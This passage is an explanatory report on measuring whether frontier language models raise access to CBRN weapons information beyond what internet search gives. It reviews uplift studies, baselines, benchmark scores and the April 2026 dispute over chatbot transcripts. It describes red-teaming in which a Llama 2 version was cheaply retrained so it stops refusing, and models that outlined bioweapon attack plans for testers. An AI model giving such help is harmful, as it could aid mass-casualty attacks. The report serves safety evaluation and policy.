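# Do frontier language models raise access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons information beyond internet search?

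## What would count as a model giving more than an internet search?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people through toxic chemicals, disease-causing organisms and the toxins they produce, radiation, or a nuclear explosion. Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, including a good deal of scientific writing. Since about 2023, developers and governments have wanted to know whether the most capable models, called frontier models, enable people to make CBRN weapons they could not otherwise make. Several companies promised the White House that year that they would test their models for dangerous abilities. Most of the public evidence since then concerns biology.

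Much of the science behind chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is already public because it also has peaceful uses. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. So a model that states a dangerous fact may have added nothing, since the user could have found it in a library. The relevant measure is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have, which is usually called uplift. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines uplift as the added risk from a new technology compared with existing ones, such as web search. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses "marginal risk" for much the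 same quantity.

People have disagreed about what sort of difference should count. One test is whether a model supplies new information. Peppin and colleagues cite a United States commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models supplied no information beyond what was already on the internet, and so did not significantly raise the risk of someone making a bioweapon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, instead consider whether a model reduces the time, skill or judgement a person needs to turn scattered public facts into a coherent plan. The second test seems better, because a model, like a good tutor, can help someone without revealing anything secret.

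Gupta and colleagues also demonstrate why a model's output alone cannot show whether it gives more than an internet search. Specialists judged a fair share of the study's model-assisted plans to be expert-level instruction in all four CBRN domains. But when the researchers compared these plans with ones people had made using public tools alone, they confirmed a material advantage in only one domain.

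### Compared with what?

A would-be weapon maker without a language model has roughly three places to turn, and they differ in what they cost.

A web search is almost free, but it takes hours and some skill, since the searcher has to know which words to type and which results to distrust. It also leaves a record with the search company, though among a great many innocent searches. The scientific literature is more reliable but slower to use. Some of it is behind paywalls, and most of it assumes a trained reader. A paid expert brings the skill and saves time, but charges for it, and is a second person who knows about the project and may refuse or go to the police. For anyone with a criminal purpose, that exposure is probably the largest drawback of the three sources, and the hardest to measure.

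A language model costs about as much to use as an internet search and answers somewhat like an expert. The risk that a user's suspicious requests will be detected depends on the model. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind monitor account behaviour, and developers use software that detects and blocks suspicious requests. No company monitors a model that a user has downloaded and runs at home.

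Experiments usually combine the search and literature baselines in one comparison group, called an internet-only control, whose members may search the web but may not use a language model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, this group could use search engines, public databases, preprint servers and online textbooks. Its members could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they could not use email, messaging apps or any other way of getting outside help.

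The rule against outside help makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the model, but it also rules out hiring an expert. Studies instead report an expert baseline, the score that trained specialists reach on the same questions without a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave specialists 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them use any resource except language models and colleagues. The resulting score measures what specialists can do alone in that time, so it doesn't show how well a beginner would do with a hired specialist's help.

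The web itself keeps changing, which complicates things further. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so Zhang and colleagues had to send their control group to a plain results tab, and the laboratory trial blocked such features with firewalls. An internet-only control today is a reconstruction of the internet as it was a few years ago. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company decides what safeguards a model needs, makes this explicit and measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. (OpenAI is now revising that policy, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August.)

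Some developers instead compare a new model with one already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared novices using its new model, Beam, with novices using Kimi K3, a rival model already on the market. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether one more release changes anything, but it cannot show whether either model helps novices more than a search engine does. If every developer compared its model only with the last one released, small increases could also add up to a large one that nobody had measured. Using a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does, avoids this problem.

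### Four kinds of help

"More than a search" could mean several things, and a model might supply one without the others.

The simplest kind of help is finding information, where the user asks a question and gets an answer that was already on the web. Putting scattered information together is harder. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk, contrasts typing a question and receiving everything already combined with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". A third kind of help is correcting mistakes. A tutor, and perhaps a model, can point out a wrong step in someone's plan, which a textbook cannot do. The last is practical success, where the person becomes able to do the work with real materials.

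Gupta and colleagues measured two kinds of uplift. For generative uplift, they compared the plans of participants who used a model from the start with those of people who had only a search engine. For revisionist uplift, they had another group plan without the model, then return on a second day to improve the plan with its help. In at least one domain, the two measures showed statistically significant effects in opposite directions, so a study that measured only one could have misled its readers. Revisionist uplift is a little harder to interpret, because people who return to their own work for four more hours might improve it without a model.

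"Access to information" covers finding facts and putting them together. It can reasonably include correcting a user's mistakes, since a correction is still information, fitted to the user's case. It does not include practical success. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a harmful intention through an idea and a design to a physical agent and its release, and they place access to information near the beginning. Later links need equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. A model could therefore greatly increase access to information while barely increasing the chance of an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes roughly this pattern in the current evidence on biology, with large uplift in information and low, uncertain uplift across the whole chain.

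Speed is a factor in all four kinds of help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines uplift partly as doing complex research tasks faster. Experiments have deadlines (Gupta and colleagues gave their participants six hours for a first plan), so a model that only saves time will raise measured success. Some of that advantage might disappear for someone with months to spare.

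### Whose ability, and which version of the model?

A novice has little or no training in the relevant science, but each study draws the line differently. For the biology scenario in their Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues wanted people who had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a life sciences degree. Zhang and colleagues asked for little or no experience with complex biological experiments, and 47 of their 57 participants had a scientific or technical background and could program. Company policies are less specific. OpenAI's framework refers to anyone with a basic relevant technical background. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. A biology graduate could therefore have been a typical case for Anthropic but too qualified for the Amazon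 study. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

Transformer gives the usual reason for concentrating on novices, which is that few people have both the training and the desire to commit such an attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain very rare. If a model supplied the missing skill, people with the motive would be more dangerous.

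Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners from every domain except nuclear, arguing that such people could not act on a model's guidance. That may be right, but the study assumes it in the other domains instead of testing it, so it would miss a model good enough to help a complete beginner succeed. They also excluded experts, partly because experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. That seems wrong for a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because experts would raise the scores of both groups and more likely shrink the gap. Their stronger reason is that safety policies mostly focus on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat.

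For trained scientists, the worry is instead that a model might help them do something no one has done before. Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's highest biological threshold, called Critical, covers this case and systems that could complete the work with no human involved. A state programme can hire experts and buy equipment, so it probably gains least from a model's explanations, though a model might still save it time. Other groups fall in between, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which produced a nerve agent and attacked the Tokyo subway with it in 1995. Better chemistry instruction would not have solved the problem Transformer describes, which is that the cult never worked out how to carry out the attack as planned.

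A study needs to specify the model it tests as carefully as the user. The public product refuses many harmful requests, so testing it shows what an ordinary user would get today. Developers often also test a helpful-only model, which they have not trained to refuse, and this comes closer to showing what the system can provide. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that publishing only results with safeguards on can make a model look safer than it will be once someone bypasses the safeguards. Scoring rules can also make refusal look like inability. On one set of virology tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero whenever it refused, so a low score there could reflect either refusals or a lack of knowledge.

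### Ratios, differences and chance

In a hypothetical trial, 5 of 50 people complete a task with only the internet, and 10 of another 50 complete it with a model. In a second hypothetical trial, with an easier task, 30 of 50 succeed without the model and 40 of 50 succeed with it.

| | Without model | With model | Risk ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2.0 | 10 points |
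| Easier task | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 1.33 | 20 points |

The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. The absolute difference is the rate with the model minus the rate without it, in percentage points. The model helps more on the hard task when measured by the ratio, because it doubles success there, but more on the easier task when measured by the difference, because it adds 20 successes for every 100 people instead of 10. Both measures are valid. The difference is more useful for estimating how many more people would succeed, which also requires a guess at how many would try. The ratio measures the change relative to the success rate without the model, so it can look dramatic when that rate is very low.

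Either number could be partly luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would catch the true value in about 95 of 100 repeats of the study. With the standard approximation, the interval for the difference on the hard task runs from about 4 points worse with the model to 24 points better, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.7 to 5.4. The data are compatible with no help and also with a fivefold gain. On the easier task, the interval runs from about 2 to 38 points better, which just excludes zero, so the evidence that the model helped is stronger there even though the ratio is smaller.

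Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a model raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, a study with 50 people in each group would have a little under a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, meaning one that would turn up less than 5% of the time if the model had no effect. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 people in each group. A small study that reports no significant uplift may have been too small to detect it.

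In a very large study, by contrast, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted uplift as material only if the gap was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale on which their experts marked the plans. Under a similar rule, the gap on the invented hard task would be just large enough but not statistically significant, while the gap on the easier task would meet both requirements.

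Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only control group, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the ratio means little without the control group's accuracy, because a fourfold rise could be from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%.

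## How do developers compare a model's answers with searches, the literature and paid experts?

A trial like the one Zhang and colleagues ran needs dozens of participants and many hours of their time. Developers more often leave out ordinary users and compare the model's answers directly with what a search, a paper or a specialist supplies for the same question. This is quicker, and a developer can repeat it for every new model, but it measures only the quality of the answers. A person would still have to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and act on it. Nearly all the published comparisons concern biology, including some that companies label as CBRN.

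### Making the comparison

Developers start with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would have to do and where they would probably get stuck. They base the test questions on those sticking points. For OpenAI's tests, Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, helped write questions and detailed marking schemes. The questions covered the main stages from a first idea to the release of an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes them. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes long-form questions from the same source.

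Testers then collect the model's answers, and small choices at this stage can change the scores. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters, and SecureBio ran each knowledge test at least ten times. Refusals make scoring harder. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about dangerous human pathogens. Scoring only the questions a model answers avoids mistaking refusals for ignorance, but it compares that model with others on a different and possibly easier set of questions. GPT-5.5 also sometimes gave a partly correct answer while refusing, so a recorded refusal doesn't prove that the user got no help.

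The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers. The scoring software treated these clear answers as blank until Reflection's researchers set it to ignore the sign.

Developers ought to compare a model's answers separately with those from a timed web search, a search of the scientific papers, and a specialist working alone. Instead, they usually compare them with the answers of a specialist who has an internet connection, which combines all three sources in one score. A model that beats this demanding standard has presumably also beaten what the same specialist could find by searching. But developers can't tell from that score whether a model that falls short is still far better than anything a beginner could find.

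People and models also have to answer the same question for their scores to be comparable. In one part of a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave people instructions that left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria. They marked people on the other seven criteria but marked the models on all ten.

A computer can mark multiple-choice answers against a key. Longer answers need a marking scheme and a judge. The judge should not know which answers came from the model, because expecting models to be dangerous or useless may bias the marks. Models have a recognisable style, so hiding the source properly would mean rewriting every answer in a common format before marking.

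Specialists' time is expensive, and some developers now use other models to mark the answers. OpenAI used a version of its o1-preview model without safeguards, checked its marks against those of a trusted biosecurity expert, and revised the marking scheme in response to the expert's feedback. Reflection used three models and took the majority vote. All three were versions of models that Reflection was testing, so each helped to mark its own answers. The vote limits the resulting errors, but not if the models make the same mistake about the biology.

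### What a comparison can establish

How much a developer can learn from a good or bad score depends on the argument the score is meant to support. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several large AI developers share safety practices and information, describes three common approaches in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model judged safe without safeguards, its developer can infer that it is acceptable too. If it performs about as well as a model that specific safeguards have made safe, the developer can adopt similar safeguards. This approach takes few resources because it often needs only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

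The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a relative assessment, comparing a coding model from Meta with open models of similar ability. Meta's model did no better than the others at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols or on two tests of practical knowledge about viruses and other pathogens. Yet on the two pathogen tests it scored roughly as well as human experts. A model can therefore pass a relative assessment while matching specialists, because the models it is compared with match them too. The conclusion depends on the earlier judgement that those models were safe.

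In a bottleneck assessment, the developer tests a model for one capability that would remove an obstacle to an attack. If experts think that novices fail for lack of laboratory skill, for example, the developer tests whether the model can supply that skill. If it clearly can't, the developer can argue that the risk stays low even if everyone has the model. The argument holds only if the experts chose a real obstacle that an attacker couldn't get around some other way.

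In a threat simulation, people attempt a safe substitute for a long part of an attack, some with the model and some without it. This method can quantify the risk and doesn't require anyone to have identified the right obstacle. It is also the most expensive method and needs enough participants to detect an effect. The Frontier Model Forum says developers move to more demanding assessments as models improve, but acknowledges that the distinction between a bottleneck test and a simulation is unclear.

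Comparing answers alone can support a relative or a bottleneck assessment, but it can't replace a simulation, because nobody attempts the work. The comparison is most persuasive when the model does badly, since a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be able to guide anyone through the work. A model that answers them well may still be unable to do so.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

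The most widely used expert baseline comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published in 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test, the questions target knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work and hard to find through web searches. They cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but exclude openly hazardous material.

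*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on the questions that person had answered.

Strict marking accounts for much of why the virologists averaged only 22%. In the recommended format, each question has four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or just over 22%. Someone who is right 90% of the time on each statement would score 53%, which is about where the best models now are. On these invented assumptions, improving from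 78% to 90% on each statement more than doubles the score.

There is a case for giving no credit to a mostly right answer, because one wrong belief can ruin an experiment. But under this marking, one test-taker can score twice as high as another without knowing twice as much.

Scores on the test have kept rising. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled across 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in April 2026 and outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Among the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

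SecureBio has built three sister tests, and all three show the same pattern. The table gives its scores for the two OpenAI models. The specialists' figures for the sister tests are SecureBio's reference points, which Reflection cites in the Beam report.

| Test | What it covers | Specialists | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 22.1% on average | 52.0% | about 54% |
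| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | median below 33% | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens of concern | median below 31% | 64.7% | above every specialist |
| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge, in free-form answers | mean below 14% | 53.2% | 68% |

These scores are not precise to a decimal place. SecureBio's later report describes the 68% on World-Class Biology as about nine points above GPT-5.5, which would put GPT-5.5 near 59%, not the 53.2% that SecureBio recorded for the pre-release version. The version of a model and the way testers run it can evidently shift a score by several points. The specialists also often answered only some of the questions. One specialist outscored GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology but had answered just two questions in their own field. Still, gaps of 20 to 50 points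 are far too large for these details to explain.

Open models, which users can run on their own computers, have reached similar levels. In July 2026 SecureBio released a revised virology test with 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. Virologists scored 21.1% on those 107. Reflection tested 13 open models on the same 107 questions without search tools. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original test because the questions differ. On the test about human pathogens, all 13 open models beat the specialists' reference score.

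The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also published comparisons with experts in 2025. In these too, leading models approached or exceeded specialists' performance on tests of biological knowledge.

Comparing models with human experts is therefore no longer much use for telling new models apart. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk and had clearly outscored the experts. The virology test was an exception when Epoch AI wrote, and scores on it can still rise somewhat above 54%. But once a model has outscored every specialist who took a test, a higher score can't show that it has become more capable relative to people.

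A current model seems to answer hard written questions about practical virology better than a specialist with a search engine does. People who would otherwise have only a search engine therefore have access to something better. This doesn't show whether beginners can make use of it, although Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models exceeded the expert baseline on several tests of this kind.

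### Questions that a search answers badly

The virology test compares models with people who can search, but it doesn't show how much a search alone would help. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, tried to build a comparison with search into the questions. They say existing benchmarks check whether a model is right, but not whether it is more helpful than traditional sources. They also object that benchmarks leave out the non-biological parts of an attack, and that questions about harmless organisms may not accurately measure what a model knows about dangerous ones.

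The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has 1,010 open-ended prompts, selected from more than 7,000 candidates. A prompt qualified only if traditional search tools could not easily answer it. The answer might not be on the web, might take hours to assemble, or might need analysis that a simple search doesn't provide. In other cases, the search returned inaccurate information.

For a pilot, the researchers ran the prompts through an open model they chose not to name, after taking steps to reduce its refusals. Fifteen specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations then rated the answers, each covering roughly 200 to 400. They scored accuracy, completeness and danger to the public from 0 to 10, and rated how novel each answer was and how likely a user would be to accept it. The researchers discarded outlying ratings and took the median of the rest for each answer.

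Accuracy averaged 7.3, completeness 4.8 and danger 3.4. Under the stricter of two standards, an answer counted as giving uplift if it scored at least 6 on all three scales, and 10% of the answers did. When the researchers raised the minimum to 8, 1% did. They concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk to biosecurity, but called its low refusal rate a concern.

The gap between accuracy and completeness is probably the most informative result. The model's answers were usually right but often left out steps a person would need, which is roughly what one would expect from a source that is better than a search but not good enough to follow.

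The pilot has some serious weaknesses as a comparison, though. Nobody scored search results on the same scales. Ackerman and colleagues chose prompts on which a search had done badly and inferred uplift from that, so a model answer scoring 6 counts the same whether the best search result would have scored 2 or 5. Their selection also removed the questions on which a search does well, so the results can't show how often a model beats a search across everything an attacker might ask. The specialists also knew that every answer came from a model.

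One of the reported results is also inconsistent with its breakdown by category. Under a looser standard, which counts an answer if it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete, the overall figure is 47.6%. But every category is between 76% and 94%, and an overall figure can't be lower than all of its parts. The 10% figure is consistent with its breakdown, which ranges from 0% to 16%.

### The o1-preview tests of 2024

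In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that, unlike GPT-4o and older models, o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan a CBRN attack. As a result, it raised its CBRN risk rating from low to medium. Medium meant meaningful help for existing experts, while the next level, high, meant meaningful help for anyone with basic training in a relevant field. OpenAI said o1-preview had not reached high because making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models could not replace.

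Luca Righetti, whose employer Open Philanthropy had funded two of the tests involved, examined the evidence for that second claim soon afterwards. He argued that a written test can support the claim that a model cannot help a novice in the laboratory only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. OpenAI had cited three multiple-choice biology tests, and Righetti thought none met both conditions.

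| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, on finding errors in laboratory protocols | 57% | 74.5%; final version 81% | about 79%, with Google |
| Gryphon Scientific's questions on tacit knowledge | 66.7% | 69.1% | OpenAI reported no score |
| Cloning Scenarios, on multi-step work with DNA | 39.4% | 39.4% | about 60%, with specialist software |

ProtocolQA may well be easier than coaching a novice, but o1-preview did about as well on it as specialists who could use Google. OpenAI's report left out that comparison, so Righetti had to take it from the benchmark's creators.

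The tacit knowledge questions seemed harder and more relevant, since their answers were supposed to be obscure to anyone outside the field. But without an expert baseline, nobody could tell whether a score of 69% was a failure. Righetti pointed out that answer keys contain mistakes, and that only 74% of the questions in one well-known graduate-level science set had uncontroversially correct answers. If Gryphon's questions had similar flaws, 69% might already have been expert level.

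Only on Cloning Scenarios did o1-preview fall clearly short. Righetti doubted that this said much, because the test's authors had designed it to measure help with professional research and it may be harder than some of the work an attacker would do. The specialists could also break each problem into parts and use DNA software, while the model had to answer in one go without tools. (The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview such software and found no clear effect on this test, which weakens that particular objection.)

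Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell from these tests whether o1-preview could help a novice make a weapon, and he doubted that OpenAI could tell either. That seems right, though his argument doesn't affect OpenAI's other finding, that the model's answers helped experts more than a search did.

The researcher who created BioLP-bench, another test of protocol troubleshooting, raised a further problem in reply to Righetti. Two models had scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA, but 7% and 17% on BioLP-bench. If two tests of supposedly the same skill can show such different gaps between the same models, a developer's choice of test could decide whether its model looks safe.

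OpenAI had said in its report that the written tests were an early indicator and that it was developing full laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Some of its later practice addresses Righetti's complaints, though they may not have prompted it. For the gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested helpful-only versions with web browsing, including some it had deliberately trained for harmful use. It compared these with rival models that had neither browsing nor that training, so any lead for gpt-oss partly reflects the difference in test conditions.

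### Which baselines have companies promised and reported?

Companies have described their baselines in different ways. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use either the internet or a model, with the internet as the explicit baseline. Other companies have named experts as the baseline. For example, one developer commits in its safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to test how well models answer questions about biological weapons development "relative to expert ability". Neither description separates a search of the scientific literature from ordinary web access, so a reader can't tell how much of the baseline came from papers.

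Companies have reported results inconsistently even when using the same test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all of which included a version of the virology test. The o3 and Opus 4 reports gave the human baseline but no labelled confidence intervals, while Google's gave the intervals but omitted the baseline. OpenAI and Google had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the three reports which model had the largest lead over specialists, or how certain that lead was.

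A shared test has made comparison somewhat easier. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by TakeOverBench, major developers share the virology test through the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio has also posted its scores for models from nine companies on a public dashboard, so outsiders no longer depend entirely on what each developer publishes.

### The dispute of April 2026

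Developers also pay specialists to red-team models, which means questioning them freely to see whether they give dangerous help. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours red-teaming GPT-5.5. They judged that its high-level answers would probably do little for novices but might help experienced people find promising directions. Red-teaming can reveal things that no fixed set of questions would, but it usually has no comparison group.

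That became a public argument in April 2026, when the New York Times published an article that also ran as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Scientists, some of whom had tested models for AI companies, had given the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said a model had planned an attack for him while he was testing it before release. He was most disturbed that it answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied transcripts from three companies' models. Another scientist, who was not named, had received a long set of instructions from a Google product. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have helped someone with bad intentions.

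The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. Google said its biologists had found that the information in the Gemini answers Esvelt supplied was publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI said that one of its model's answers would not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act. Google also said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. This is a sensible precaution, but it suggests that public availability was not the company's only test of what a model should provide.

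The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an untrained person could build a virus, but he too worried about experienced people using AI.

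In The Star's account, neither Google's biologists nor the newspaper's specialists compared the transcripts with the best answers someone could have found without a model. Without that comparison, the two sides can easily end up arguing about different things. A plan may not be public even if every fact in it is, and the scientists were mostly alarmed by how the facts were selected and arranged. But an expert who finds an answer chilling may be reacting to its tone, or to seeing in one place what a competent searcher could have put together in an afternoon.

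A fairly ordinary experiment could settle much of this. A trusted body would hold the transcripts in confidence, along with the same testers' less alarming conversations, because a dozen striking examples can't be used to estimate how often a model produces them. It would then give the same questions to people with similar training who had search engines and scientific papers but no model, and to specialists working alone, and record how long everyone took. Specialists would mark all the answers, without knowing their sources, for accuracy, completeness and usefulness to a particular kind of user.

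If the searchers produced equally good answers within an hour or two, the companies' defence would hold. If they found the separate facts but could not combine them into a workable plan, or needed weeks to do it, the scientists would be right that the models add something. The model's answers might also contain errors so serious that anyone who followed them would fail, which would support Sanderford.

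Relman's observation needs a slightly different test. Searchers given his list of questions would already have some of the help that disturbed him, because the model raised points he had not considered. Some participants would therefore have to start from a goal and work out for themselves what to ask. The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues came close to this, since its participants wrote whole plans with either a model or public tools alone, but no one has published such a comparison for the conversations that started the argument.

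## Did the models of 2023 and 2024 help people plan better than the internet did?

People argued about missing comparison groups long before the dispute of April 2026. In 2023 several groups of researchers warned that chatbots could help people plan a biological attack, but none measured how people did with a search engine alone. RAND, OpenAI and Meta added that comparison in 2024. None of the three reported a statistically significant benefit from using a model, although OpenAI's results were in that direction.

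These studies tested models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which newer models surpassed long ago. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* began in June 2025 with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and even those are several generations old. The early studies still matter because people drew strong conclusions from them about whether governments should regulate AI. Nearly all of this work concerned biology. Meta's trial also covered chemical weapons, and none of the studies covered radiological or nuclear weapons.

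### Warnings without a control group

In an early classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students and instructors with no scientific training, working in three groups of three or four, spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and pointed to published laboratory methods. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, once scientists had credibly identified them.

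All three groups had chatbots, so there was no control. A fourth group with only a search engine would have shown how much students could find in an hour of ordinary searching. According to Soice and colleagues, the chatbots found the same published methods that an expert would have chosen. This suggests that the answers were good, but it also means that a search could in principle have found those methods. The students also had a head start because experts had spoken to the class about biological risk. Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations and called their work a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records.

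Anthropic's claim in July 2023 was bolder because it explicitly mentioned the internet. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning the company's model through an interface without the public product's monitoring. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) concluded that models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology compared with internet access alone, and could let people do things they otherwise couldn't. It described both effects as "likely small today", but growing fast enough to become a real danger within two or three years.

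Anthropic reported no control group for this comparison, and it listed measuring a model's speed advantage over a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. The claim about the internet therefore rested on the judgement of people with decades of experience, who have some idea of what is hard to find but can be wrong. Six months later, OpenAI's researchers found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than they had expected. Anthropic withheld the details of its findings because they were sensitive, so outsiders could not check them.

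The third exercise compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with each other, not with the internet. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described a hackathon with 17 participants, who ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. They played terrorists who openly stated their intentions, and they had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. Each participant put requests to both versions side by side. The ordinary chat version almost always refused. The second, which other developers had retrained not to refuse, nearly always tried to answer. Everyone could also search the web.

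All but one participant found the unrestricted version much more helpful. This supports the researchers' main argument that safeguards offer little protection once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Retraining Llama 2 had cost about $200. But every participant had both versions and the web, so the hackathon could not show whether the unrestricted model was any better than the web alone.

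None of the participants found enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The researchers then showed that the model would supply each missing piece if someone asked the right question. Someone could get through a whole plan in 30 minutes if they recognised and ignored the wrong answers. That condition is demanding, because people who can spot mistakes in virology need the model least. The participants lost a lot of time to papers and facts the model had invented.

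Gopal and colleagues expected people to object that the information was already public. When they drew up their checklist of key facts, they knew that online sources and scientific papers contained enough to complete it. They replied that models make it quicker and easier to judge whether an idea is feasible, and that this ease affects what people do. The reply is reasonable, but it concerns speed and effort, and they could have tested it by timing a group that had only the web.

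### RAND's planning teams

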